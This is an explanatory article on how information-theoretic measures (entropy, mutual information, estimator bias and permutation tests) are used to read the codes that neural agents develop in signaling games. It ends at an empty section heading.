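# Reading Emergent Languages: What Entropy and Symbol Statistics Show About the Codes Neural Agents Learn

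## What is an emergent language, and what does it mean to read one?

An emergent language is a code that artificial agents develop while they learn a task together. The agents are usually small neural networks that can pass each other symbols from a fixed alphabet. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and no one tells the agents how to use them. If training goes well, the agents learn a mapping from inputs to discrete messages that solves the task, but the experimenters have no dictionary for it. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* that without careful experimental design, such a language may have neither words in the familiar sense nor sentences.

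Interest in these codes began in evolutionary linguistics, as a way to simulate how human language arose. Machine-learning researchers have since begun studying when networks develop compositional codes, in which the meaning of a message comes from the meanings of its parts. Bailey and colleagues argue that agents with no prior language suit this question better than large language models, which have already learned compositional language from their training text. There is also a practical motive, because people can't use messages they don't understand to work out why an agent acted as it did. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) gave human monitoring, for example to detect faults, as a reason to want better measures. Language models now play the same games, so they raise the same oversight problem.

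### The signaling game

The standard experiment derives from a model that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) explains the model with Lewis's own example, Paul Revere's lantern code. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British army is coming by land or by sea, but he can only hang lanterns in the tower. Revere can organise the defence, but he can see only the lanterns. The sexton follows a rule for how many lanterns to hang given what he sees, and Revere follows a rule for how to act given the number of lanterns. Both men gain if the action fits the invasion and lose if it doesn't.

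A code in which one lantern means land and two mean sea works, and so does the reverse. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) reduces the signaling game to two states and two messages, where exactly two perfect codes exist, each the other with its messages swapped. The paper treats learning in this game as reinforcement from shared reward. The payoffs favour neither code, so which one the players end up with depends on the accidents of learning, and nobody can work out what a symbol means from the symbol alone.

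Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had neural networks play the game. Each round uses two photographs drawn at random from pictures of 463 everyday things, and one of the two is the target. The sender receives both pictures, with the target first, and outputs one symbol from an alphabet of 10 or 100. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two pictures in random order, then picks one. If it picks the target, both agents score 1; otherwise both score 0. This score is the only feedback, so the sender is never told which symbol it should have sent.

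The agents learned to pick the target in 99 to 100 percent of test games, and one type of sender managed this with only two of its 100 symbols. A receiver choosing between two pictures is right half the time by guessing, and a two-way distinction that usually separates the pictures lets it get most of the remaining games right. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what the symbols stand for. It also doesn't show whether both agents interpret a symbol the same way, so *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) records agreement in interpretation separately from success.

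Later experiments vary the game. The receiver may have to choose among many candidates, or reconstruct the input from the message alone. Most senders now produce a sequence of symbols, which makes it possible to ask whether messages contain word-like units or grammar.

### Training through a discrete channel

Neural networks learn by using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the error. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Discrete symbols block this calculation because a small change in the sender's weights usually leaves the chosen symbol the same and occasionally switches it to another. Bailey and colleagues found the same two workarounds in almost all the studies they reviewed.

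Gumbel-Softmax relaxation replaces the symbol, during training, with a blend of symbols. If the sender gives symbol i the probability pᵢ, the blend gives it the weight

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where gᵢ is random noise and τ, the temperature, sets how sharp the blend is. As τ approaches zero, almost all the weight falls on one symbol. Because the blend changes smoothly with the sender's weights, the receiver's error can pass back through it.

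REINFORCE, an older method from reinforcement learning, keeps real symbols. The sender draws a message at random from its own probabilities, and the receiver acts on it. The update then makes that message more probable if the result beat a running average and less probable if it fell short. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) presents a software toolkit that includes both methods and a hybrid, which trains the receiver by ordinary gradients and only the sender by REINFORCE. Both methods are still used. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses Gumbel-Softmax, while *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) uses the hybrid with a graded reward instead of 0 or 1.

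After training, the experimenter freezes the agents and collects their messages by greedy decoding: at each position the sender outputs its most probable symbol, so each input yields exactly one message. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) fed the sender all 256 possible inputs of a number-guessing game; for a game with images, they used a sample of pictures held back from training. A language model sampled at random can answer the same prompt differently from one round to the next, so in *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) took the most frequent message for each object over the last 50 of 200 rounds. Most methods for reading a code start from the resulting table of inputs and messages.

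### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The measures come from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory. Shannon set meaning aside at the outset, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". What counted was that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages, some more probable than others. The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is on average:

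H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n outcomes are equally likely.

Take four equally likely objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. A sender transmits A for the first three and B for the blue square. Message A then has probability 3/4 and B has probability 1/4, so the entropy of the message is

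H(M) = −(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty left about one variable, on average, once a reader knows another:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y)

Before any message arrives, the uncertainty about the object's colour is 1 bit. Message B removes that uncertainty, since only the blue square produces B. Message A leaves two red objects and one blue one, so the uncertainty is about 0.92 bits. Weighting these values by how often each message occurs gives H(colour|M) = (3/4) × 0.92 + (1/4) × 0 ≈ 0.69 bits.

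Mutual information is the drop from one figure to the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here I(colour; M) = 1 − 0.69 ≈ 0.31 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the colour also reduces uncertainty about the message by 0.31 bits. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

The figure is larger for the object as a whole. The object has 2 bits of entropy, of which about 1.19 remain once the message is known, so I(object; M) ≈ 0.81 bits, the same as the entropy of the message. The two are equal because, under greedy decoding, the input determines the message, so H(M|input) = 0 and H(M) = I(input; M), as Kharitonov and colleagues note for their own agents. Message frequencies alone then give the total information the messages carry about the inputs, but they don't show what that information is about.

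Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, an early commentary on Shannon, warned against confusing information with meaning. A message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. Weaver illustrated the bit with an example that also fits the codes below. Three on-off relays have eight joint settings, from 000 to 111, and so can store 3 bits.

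### Two codes with the same messages

Suppose the inputs are eight objects that differ in colour c (red 0, blue 1), shape s (circle 0, square 1) and size z (small 0, large 1). Talebirad and colleagues used the same objects with their language models. A message is a string of three symbols, each 0 or 1. The positional code sends (c, s, z). The parity code sends (c xor s, s xor z, c xor s xor z). The xor ("exclusive or") of two bits is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ, and the xor of three bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

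| Object | Positional code | Parity code |
|---|---|---|
| small red circle | 000 | 000 |
| large red circle | 001 | 011 |
| small red square | 010 | 111 |
| large red square | 011 | 100 |
| small blue circle | 100 | 101 |
| large blue circle | 101 | 110 |
| small blue square | 110 | 010 |
| large blue square | 111 | 001 |

Someone who knows the positional code can interpret each symbol separately. A 0 in first place means red, whatever follows. In the parity code, four objects have a 0 in first place. Two are red and two blue, two are circles and two squares, and two are small and two large, so the 0 alone doesn't narrow down color, shape or size. The same is true of the symbols in the other two places.

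The parity code loses no information, though. If its symbols are m₁, m₂ and m₃, then c = m₂ xor m₃, z = m₁ xor m₃, and s = m₁ xor m₂ xor m₃. The object is red if the last two symbols agree, small if the first and last agree, and a circle if the message has an even number of 1s. Since every message identifies a single object, no two objects share a message, and the eight objects use all eight strings.

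If the objects are equally likely, each string has probability 1/8 under both codes, so any quantity calculated from the messages alone is the same for both. The entropy is 3 bits, the eight strings contain twelve 0s and twelve 1s, and each of the four possible pairs of neighbouring symbols occurs four times. More data would not help distinguish the codes, because the two distributions are equal. The mutual information between whole objects and whole messages would not help either, because it is also 3 bits for both. Measures that pair single symbols with single attributes do distinguish the codes, but calculating them requires the objects as well as the messages.

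There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the eight strings to the eight objects, and all of them have the same statistics as these two codes. Only 48 give each attribute its own position in the string (six orders of the attributes, times eight ways to choose which symbol stands for which value). Most of the others follow no rule as simple as the parity code's. Planer and Godfrey-Smith make the same point about binary numerals, where randomising which string stands for which number destroys the syntax but keeps every string.

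Part of this argument depends on equal likelihood. If red objects were three times as common as blue ones, the positional code would have a 0 in first place three times out of four. In the parity code, each place would stay evenly split, but the last two symbols would agree three times out of four. The codes would therefore have different symbol counts, though whole messages would still have the same entropy because both codes remain one-to-one. An outsider could not tell from either pattern that the skewed attribute was colour.

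Whether the positional code or the parity code works better may depend on what the receiver has to recover from the message. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) reports a related test with two hand-written codes for inputs made of two numbers, each with 31 possible values. One code sent the two numbers unchanged, and the other sent their difference and their sum, modulo 31. Both codes had the same 961 messages. When a recurrent network had to recover the original numbers, it mastered the training data in about 5 passes with the plain code and about 20 with the mixed one, and its accuracy on unseen combinations was 97 percent with the plain code and 8 percent with the mixed one. When the network had to recover the difference and the sum instead, the results almost exactly reversed, with 6 percent accuracy for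 the plain code and 97 percent for the mixed one.

How easy a code is to analyse depends on what the reader wants from it, and may also depend on who the reader is. *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (2021) presents artificial grammars that networks learn easily but people fail to recognise as compositional, and one that people can understand but networks cannot. A code that looks opaque to a person may therefore be orderly to the receiving network.

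### Three questions about a code

"Reading a code" can mean finding out what regularities its messages have, which inputs they vary with, or what the receiver does with them, and these questions can have conflicting answers. Weaver similarly distinguished how accurately symbols are transmitted, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively that meaning affects conduct.

Regularities are the easiest to study because someone with only a log of the messages can count symbols, look for recurring strings and measure lengths. But a sender that cycled through the same four messages regardless of its input would produce very strong regularities without communicating anything about that input.

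To find out what messages vary with, a reader has to compare them with inputs. Mutual information measures how strongly the two are related. Lowe and colleagues call any statistical dependence between an agent's messages and what it observes or does "positive signaling". What the comparison can find depends on the features the experimenter chooses, so an analysis in terms of colour, shape and size can only find those features or combinations of them.

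Their counterpart for the receiver is "positive listening", meaning that messages change the behaviour of the agent that receives them. A sender can keep signaling even when the receiver doesn't listen. In the number-guessing game of Kharitonov and colleagues, the sender saw an eight-bit number and the receiver saw some of its bits. In one version the receiver saw all eight and needed no message, yet the messages still carried considerable information about the number. When the experimenters shuffled the messages, so that the receiver got ones that belonged to other numbers, its performance did not change. Entropy and mutual information would both have suggested a working language, even though the receiver was ignoring the messages.

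A receiver may also use only part of a message. If the agents with the eight objects were rewarded for colour alone, a receiver of the positional code could ignore the last two symbols, and a receiver of the parity code could ignore the first, even though the messages still varied with all three attributes. Kharitonov and colleagues saw something like this in the trained agents they used to demonstrate their toolkit. The agents had to transmit images of handwritten digits in two symbols, and the experimenters fed all 100 possible messages to the receiver to see what it drew. The first symbol tended to determine the digit. After some first symbols, the second changed the digit's style, and after others the receiver ignored it.

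For someone who oversees a group of agents, the receiver's side often matters most, because it bears on whether one agent's message led another to act. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) studies language models that exchange numbers while they play strategic games. It argues that structured messages alone do not establish communication, so it separately tests whether the receivers' decisions depend on the messages they got.

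## How much information do the messages carry?

Under greedy decoding, message entropy equals the mutual information between messages and inputs, so an observer can calculate how many bits the messages carry about the inputs without being able to interpret any symbols. That number is hard to judge without a comparison, so Kharitonov and colleagues calculated the minimum and maximum information a successful code could carry, then measured where trained codes fall in that range.

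### A floor and a ceiling

Let X be the sender's input, M the message, Y whatever the receiver can see for itself, and L the correct answer. The ceiling follows from the definition of mutual information:

H(M) = I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X|M) ≤ H(X)

The last step holds because conditional entropy is never negative. If the inputs have 8 bits of entropy, the messages can't have more than 8, however large the alphabet. The alphabet size also limits the entropy, since a single symbol from an alphabet of V symbols has at most log₂ V bits.

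The floor depends on the receiver. If it sees only the message, its answer A is a function of M, so H(A|M) = 0 and

H(A) = I(A; M) = H(M) − H(M|A) ≤ H(M)

When the agents always succeed, A equals L, so the messages must carry at least H(L) bits. For ten equally likely labels, that is about 3.3 bits.

A receiver with information of its own needs less. Write I(M; L|Y) for the mutual information between message and answer from the standpoint of someone who already knows Y. Then

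H(M) ≥ H(M|Y) ≥ I(M; L|Y) = H(L|Y) − H(L|M, Y)

The first inequality holds because knowing Y can't raise the average uncertainty about M. The second holds because, given Y, the message can't carry more information about the answer than its own entropy. The equality is the definition of mutual information conditional on Y. If the receiver is always right, the message and Y together determine the answer, so H(L|M, Y) = 0. This leaves H(M) ≥ H(L|Y), which means the messages must supply at least the information that the receiver lacks.

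Agents that are nearly always right can fall slightly below this floor. Fano's inequality limits how far, because it caps how much uncertainty is possible at a given error rate. If the receiver gets 1 percent of eight-bit numbers wrong, the floor drops by at most about 0.16 bits.

### Guessing a number

The number-guessing game first appeared in *Information Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper. All 256 numbers are equally likely, and the sender sends one symbol from an alphabet of 1,024. The receiver sees the last k of the number's eight bits and has to output all eight. The message therefore has to carry at least 8 − k bits of information about the number, and can carry at most 8.

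When k = 5, the receiver lacks three bits. Eight messages would be enough, one for each setting of the missing bits, with an entropy of 3 bits. A sender could also give each of the 256 numbers its own symbol. That code would have 8 bits of entropy and score just as well, because the training objective doesn't penalise the extra information. The sender's input is the same for every k, so any tendency toward the smaller code has to come from how the agents learn.

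Kharitonov and colleagues trained agents with Gumbel-Softmax, with REINFORCE and with a hybrid of the two, over many settings and random starts. They kept only the runs that reached more than 99 percent accuracy. More than half of the runs with Gumbel-Softmax and the hybrid met that threshold, compared with about 20 percent of those with REINFORCE. They had each sender's message for every possible number, so the entropies are exact, not estimated from a sample.

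The entropy stayed close to 8 − k bits for every k from 0 to 7, rising with each additional bit that the experimenters hid from the receiver, under all three training methods. Alphabets of 256 and 4,096 symbols gave similar results to 1,024. When the sender could produce a sequence of symbols, entropy still rose with the number of hidden bits, but it exceeded the minimum by more as the number of possible messages grew. This matters for interpreting other codes because most later experiments use sequences.

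### Classifying images

The other game uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The experimenters placed two digits side by side to form a two-digit number, and the label was that number modulo N, where N was 2, 4, 10, 20, 25, 50 or 100. The receiver saw only the message, so the message had to carry at least about log₂ N bits to identify the label, from 1 bit for two classes to 6.6 bits for a hundred. With an alphabet of 1,024 symbols, it could carry at most 10 bits.

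With N = 2, the label is whether the number is odd or even, which takes 1 bit to send. A sender could instead send the full number, which takes 6.6 bits, and let the receiver work out the label. About 80 percent of runs passed the threshold, here 98 percent accuracy on held-out images. In those runs the entropy stayed close to log₂ N at all seven values of N, so the agents didn't send the full number when less was enough.

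A weak receiver might explain this. If the receiver can't compute anything from a detailed description, the sender has to work out the label itself and send that. Kharitonov and colleagues tested this by adding two layers of 400 units to the receiver. Average entropy was slightly higher for 2, 10 and 20 classes but stayed close to the minimum.

The 2019 version of the game used single digits and gave the receiver the bottom rows of the image. Message entropy grew only as the receiver saw fewer rows. When the receiver saw no rows, message entropy was not significantly above 3.3 bits, the entropy of ten labels.

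### Temperature and the course of training

In both games, lower Gumbel-Softmax temperatures gave messages with lower entropy. Since a lower temperature brings training closer to a fully discrete channel, Kharitonov and colleagues concluded that the discrete channel itself creates the pressure toward simple codes.

They supported this with a memorisation experiment in which they shuffled the labels of the training images. The agents could then fit the labels only by learning thousands of arbitrary pairings, which the researchers expected would require the two networks to exchange a lot of information. A version without the discrete channel fitted the shuffled labels almost perfectly. With the channel at temperature 10, agents reached 80 percent accuracy within 200 passes through the data, but at temperature 1 they were still well below 20 percent.

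Kharitonov and colleagues also tracked entropy during training in the number game, using one successful and one failed run, picked at random, for each number of hidden bits. Entropy generally fell for senders that started above the minimum the task required, and rose for those that started below it. In the successful runs, it ended at that minimum or slightly above it. "Minimisation" is a slightly odd name for this, since the entropy of many codes grows during training until the code is good enough. The researchers argue that extra messages make coordination harder without improving the score, because the receiver has to learn every new message too.

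Failed runs ended with entropy both above and below that of successful ones, so entropy alone doesn't show whether training worked. Analysing only successful runs guarantees that no code lies far below the floor, because such a code couldn't succeed. It doesn't guarantee that codes lie near the floor rather than the ceiling, unless high-entropy codes fail more often. The failed runs give some reason to doubt that they do, but there is only one for each combination of number of hidden bits and training method, and none used REINFORCE, with which about four in five runs failed.

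### When the receiver needs no message

The game in which the receiver ignored informative messages had k = 8, where the floor is zero. Based on the other settings, one would expect its messages to carry almost no information.

Kharitonov and colleagues ran the same shuffling test at every k. Shuffling keeps the frequency of every message but breaks the link between messages and numbers. A receiver that depends on the messages must then guess the bits it lacks, and is right with probability 2^−(8−k). That is half the time when one bit is missing and once in 256 when all eight are. Accuracy dropped to about this level for every k up to 7, but barely changed at k = 8, where the receiver lacks no bits.

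When the receiver ignored the messages, the task did not push their entropy up or down. The entropy was a by-product of the sender's starting weights and training.

Unused signals don't always stay informative like this. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) describes robots that evolved to look for food. When the robots had a compass that pointed to the food, messages were redundant, as in the previous experiment, but signalling disappeared completely. Without the compass, a signal that other robots used appeared in two runs out of three.

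### Do codes carry only what the task requires?

The number and image games support the claim well, but they are favorable cases because the correct answer is exact, the agents can reach nearly perfect accuracy, and the minimum information required is easy to calculate. In other settings, codes can carry less or more information than the task seems to need.

Colour naming is one such setting. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which the sender sees one of 330 colours and sends one of 1,024 words. The receiver gets that word and two colours, and tries to pick the colour the sender saw. The experimenters made the game harder or easier by changing how similar the two colours could be.

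Chaabouni and colleagues measured a code's complexity as the mutual information between the words and the sender's intended meanings, where each meaning is a blurred patch of colours around the target. At each level of difficulty, the most accurate trained code had a complexity of between 2.17 and 2.68 bits and succeeded in 95 to 99 percent of games. They also built codes by clustering the colours, and the simplest ones that never failed had complexities of between 3.12 and 5.39 bits. The agents had more than enough words for such a code and would have scored higher with it, but training produced a simpler one.

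In the easiest tasks, by contrast, agents used more words than they needed. Two words would have been enough for perfect play, but agents developed at least three, and Chaabouni and colleagues say they have no explanation for this. The information a task requires therefore depends on the level of success one asks for, and is still only a rough guide to what the agents will send.

A code trained by reward alone can also collapse. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) trained a sender that saw a few worked examples of a rule for transforming coloured grids and sent eight symbols to a receiver, which had to apply the rule to a new grid. When training included rules of every length from the start, the sender drifted toward sending nearly the same message whatever it saw, and the pair solved only 2.3 percent of new three-step rules. The collapse sustains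 itself because the receiver learns to ignore messages that carry no information, and the sender then earns no reward for changing them.

Starting with one-step rules raised the figure to 15.8 percent, and adding a term to the sender's objective that favours different messages for different inputs raised it to 15.0 percent. Capone's collapsed codes carry far less information than the task requires, and an analysis restricted to successful runs would have excluded them. The tendency that Kharitonov and colleagues found applies to codes that work, and reward training may need help to produce such a code.

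Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, added noise to the channel and found that agents made their messages redundant to protect the content. In the simplest kind of redundancy, the sender repeats each symbol three times. This makes the messages longer but doesn't change their entropy, because the number of distinct messages and their probabilities stay the same. Messages with entropy close to the floor can therefore still be long and contain superfluous symbols.

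*Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite tendency in earlier work. It presents conventional agents as often too complex, with agents that might, for example, produce a separate signal for every colour, and its own training method explicitly limits complexity. The type of channel may explain part of this disagreement. Chaabouni and colleagues found that codes became more complex as they made the channel more continuous during training, and that the least complex codes came from REINFORCE, which uses discrete symbols throughout.

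*Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* gives weaker support from a broader sample of training settings. It reports a correlation of r = 0.57 between entropy and accuracy across runs with randomly drawn settings, but no strict minimisation of entropy.

### Training settings alone can shift entropy

Another reason for caution is that entropy can fall during training even when the messages serve no purpose. Boldt and Mortensen (2022), in *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language*, built a model of this called FILEX. It adapts the Chinese restaurant process, in which each new customer picks a table with probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there. In FILEX the tables are words, and each time the sender uses a word, it becomes more likely to use that word again.

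The model gives each of S words a weight and starts with all the weights equal:

w₁ = (1/S, …, 1/S)

xₙ ~ Multinomial(β, wₙ/‖wₙ‖₁)

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ + α xₙ/β

At each step the model draws β words at random, in proportion to their current weights, and xₙ records how often each one came up. Each draw adds α/β to that word's weight, so every step adds α in total. Dividing the weights by their sum, ‖wₙ‖₁, turns them into frequencies. The model's prediction is the entropy of these frequencies after training.

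With 64 words, the entropy starts at 6 bits. If α = 1 and β = 1, the first step gives one word just over half of the total weight, and entropy drops to about 3.9 bits. If β = 8 instead and the eight draws all land on different words, the step spreads the same amount of weight across those words, and entropy drops only to about 5.2 bits.

Entropy tends to drop in general, not just in this example. A word's expected frequency stays the same after each step, because words gain in proportion to how frequent they already are, but chance pushes the actual frequencies apart. Since entropy is a concave function of the frequencies, random movement that leaves their expected values unchanged lowers it on average. More steps and a larger α increase this movement and lower entropy. A larger β averages out the randomness and keeps entropy higher, while a larger S raises the starting entropy.

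Boldt and Mortensen matched these quantities to the settings of real neural agents. N, the number of steps, corresponds to training time, S to alphabet size, and α to the learning rate. β corresponds to both the buffer size (the number of games the agents play before each update) and the Gumbel-Softmax temperature, since raising either makes updates smoother. They then trained agents in four environments. In one, the agents earn full reward whatever they do. In the others, the receiver reconstructs a number, picks out an item from one of 32 classes, or moves toward a goal. The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, between each setting and the entropy of the words.

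| | Training time | Alphabet size | Learning rate | Buffer size | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FILEX model | −0.53 | +0.67 | −0.87 | +0.93 | +0.93 |
| Every message rewarded | −0.81 | +0.12 | −0.74 | +0.07 | +0.58 |
| Reconstructing a number | −0.17 | +0.93 | −0.35 | +0.84 | +0.68 |
| Signaling game | −0.49 | +0.15 | −0.16 | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| Navigation | −0.81 | +0.36 | −0.84 | +0.20 | +0.68 |

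The model predicted the correct direction in all 20 cases, though only 15 of the correlations had a magnitude of at least 0.2. Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge that direction is a coarse test. For example, in the reconstruction game, entropy first fell with longer training and then rose again, so a different range of training times could have produced a positive correlation. They suggest the rise occurs because agents in this game can learn useful new words more easily and so keep benefiting from further training.

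I think the most telling row is the one where every message earns a reward.

There is nothing to communicate in that environment, yet entropy fell with longer training and rose with temperature, just as it did in the real tasks. Some of the temperature effect that Kharitonov and colleagues found may therefore come from smoother updates rather than a pressure to send only what the task needs. However, the model can't explain their main result, that entropy settles near 8 − k bits as k varies, because it has no receiver and no minimum amount of information that messages must carry.

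### What follows from an entropy value

An entropy value sets an upper limit. For any property F of the inputs,

I(F; M) ≤ H(M)

so messages with 2 bits of entropy can't convey more than 2 bits about colour, shape or anything else, and no receiver can extract more from them. The limit also holds for a sender that chooses its messages partly at random, but then some of the entropy is noise and the messages carry less about the inputs than their entropy suggests.

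Messages can convey far less about a particular property than the limit allows. In one of Capone's experiments, a different reward roughly doubled the number of distinct names that the sender gave to 30 basic operations, from 6 or 7 to between 13 and 16. But the sender's messages identified a new three-step rule in only 10 to 11 percent of cases, compared with 8 to 10 percent for the collapsed code, and the sender and receiver solved only 1.9 percent of new rules. Across 50 runs, success was strongly correlated with how often the message identified the rule (rank correlation 0.92). Variety that doesn't help identify the rule still counts toward entropy, though it is of little use to the receiver.

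Entropy doesn't show what the messages mean either. The positional and parity codes for the eight objects both have 3 bits of entropy. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) notes that entropy measures treat each message as a whole, so they are less suited to codes with internal structure. Inputs that share a message need not have anything in common. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) proves that in a game where the receiver picks the target from several candidates, a code that assigns messages to inputs uniformly at random can achieve the best possible score.

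A code can have more entropy and be less useful. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a passenger who has two words to keep an inattentive driver going straight. The best code uses one word for "straight" and one for "veering". If all steering angles are equally likely and a tenth of them count as straight, this code has about 0.47 bits of entropy. A code that splits the circle of angles into two halves has 1 bit, but if the cut runs through the middle of the "straight" range, the passenger can't tell the driver whether the car is on course.

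## How can structure be told from chance?

Unlike Kharitonov and colleagues in the number game, most readers of a code have only a sample of its messages, perhaps a log of a few hundred rounds. They usually calculate entropy as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. In small samples, this plug-in estimate tends to be too low. More data reduces the error but doesn't show whether a pattern means anything, because a randomly generated code has patterns too.

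### Why small samples mislead

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice. The true entropy of a toss is 1 bit. Half the time the two tosses differ, and the plug-in estimate is also 1 bit. The other half of the time they match, and the estimate is 0 because the coin seems to land the same way every time. The estimate therefore averages 0.5 bits. The observed frequency of heads is right on average, but random errors in it lower the estimated entropy on average, just as random changes in word frequencies do in FILEX. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives the general proof.

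The plug-in estimate of mutual information usually errs the other way, coming out too high. If someone tosses two unrelated coins together twice, there is a 1 in 4 chance that both land differently the second time. One coin then seems to predict the other perfectly, and the estimate is 1 bit. In every other case it is 0. The average is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0. Since the estimate can't go below zero, no negative errors offset the accidental matches.

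In larger samples the main part of the bias has a simple form. For a variable with K possible values and N observations, plug-in entropy is too low on average by about

(K − 1)/2N

nats. A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. The formula for mutual information follows, because I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y). If X has A values, Y has B values and all AB combinations can occur, the three biases add up to

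−(A − 1)/2N − (B − 1)/2N + (AB − 1)/2N = (A − 1)(B − 1)/2N

so plug-in mutual information is too high by about that amount.

In 50 rounds of a game where the first position of the message holds one of three symbols and the object is red or blue, the bias is (2 × 1)/100 = 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits. Correcting for it would hardly change an estimate of 0.4 bits, out of the 1 bit of entropy in colour.

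Three symbols in each of three places make 27 possible messages. If we use the same 50 rounds to estimate the mutual information between whole messages and eight objects, the formula gives a bias of (26 × 7)/100 = 1.82 nats, or about 2.6 bits. Eight equally likely objects have only 3 bits of entropy, and the mutual information cannot exceed that, so the supposed bias covers nearly the whole possible range. The formula assumes that every combination of message and object occurs many times, but there are 216 combinations and only 50 observations.

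Correcting the estimate doesn't make it reliable. If a sender ignored the object and picked one of the 27 messages at random, the plug-in estimate would average about 1.8 bits, so the 2.6-bit correction is too large. If each object had its own messages, the estimate would be about 2.9 bits, and subtracting 2.6 would remove nearly all of the real information. With so little data, neither the raw estimate nor the corrected one is useful.

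The direction of the bias also depends on the code. Under greedy decoding, the mutual information between inputs and whole messages equals the entropy of the messages, so its plug-in estimate is too low. The upward bias mainly affects estimates that compare single symbols with single attributes, and estimates for agents that choose their messages partly at random.

### Better estimators

The Miller–Madow estimator adds (K − 1)/2N to the plug-in entropy, where K is the number of possible values and N is the sample size. K is often unknown, so *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) uses the number of values that appear in the sample instead. This corrects too little if some values haven't appeared. With 27 equally likely messages, the true entropy is 4.75 bits, and the plug-in estimate from 50 observations averages 4.32. Miller–Madow raises this to about 4.70 with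 the true K, and to about 4.64 with the roughly 23 distinct messages in a typical sample.

The Chao–Shen estimator uses f₁, the number of values that occur exactly once. If many values occur only once, the sample has probably missed others, so the estimator multiplies every observed probability by 1 − f₁/N. It then gives extra weight to rare values to make up for similar ones that the sample missed.

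The NSB estimator, named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each possible distribution before any data arrive. With a large K, a simple prior can almost fix the entropy estimate in advance. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) explains that NSB mixes many priors so that all values of the entropy start out about equally plausible.

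Arora and colleagues compared six entropy estimators on samples of 100 to 100,000 words from five languages. NSB got close to the true entropy with relatively few words, and Chao–Shen was almost as good. They also repeated a published study of whether the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns is related to the adjectives people use with them. Replacing the plug-in estimate with NSB lowered the estimated association from 20 to 11 percent of its maximum in Italian and from 45 to 35 percent in Arabic. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages. The plug-in figures were highest in Arabic and Greek, which had the smallest samples, and lowest in Italian and Spanish, which had the largest, which is the kind of pattern bias alone would produce.

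### Permutation tests

A permutation test avoids having to calculate the bias. The experimenter calculates the mutual information between messages and inputs, shuffles the messages randomly among the inputs, and recalculates. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share whose mutual information equals or exceeds the original value. Shuffling keeps the number of observations and the frequencies of messages and inputs the same, so the shuffled values show how large the estimate gets when messages and inputs are unrelated.

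In the example with 27 messages and eight objects, the shuffled values would average about 1.8 bits. A code with an estimate of 2.9 bits would clearly stand out, even though 50 rounds are too few to measure how much information it carries. Arora and colleagues saw the same difference between detecting a relationship and measuring it when they repeated a study of grammatical gender in ten European languages. NSB lowered the estimated mutual information between Croatian and Slovak from 0.54 to 0.46, but in tests with 1,000 permutations they found the same pairs of languages significant whichever estimator they used.

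When a sender uses greedy decoding, it's better to shuffle messages among the distinct objects than among all the rounds. The sender gives the same message every time it sees the same object, so a log of 50 rounds with eight objects contains only eight distinct object-message pairs. Shuffling the 50 rounds would treat repetitions as independent evidence.

With the eight objects and eight binary strings used earlier, one can count all 40,320 assignments instead of sampling them. The first symbol matches colour perfectly in 1 out of 35 of them, or 2.9 percent, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. But three positions and three attributes make nine pairs, and in 23 percent of the assignments at least one pair matches perfectly. An experimenter who checked all nine pairs and reported the best would find a "symbol for red", or something like it, that often in random codes.

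Estimates have the same problem. With 50 rounds, three symbols and two attribute values, the estimate for an unrelated pair averages 0.03 bits, but the largest estimate among 30 independent pairs averages about 0.12 bits. To allow for this, the experimenter can recalculate the estimate for every pair after each shuffle, keep the largest, and compare the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. Another option is to adjust the p-values for the number of tests, as *When Numbers Start Talking* does.

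### What each random control rules out

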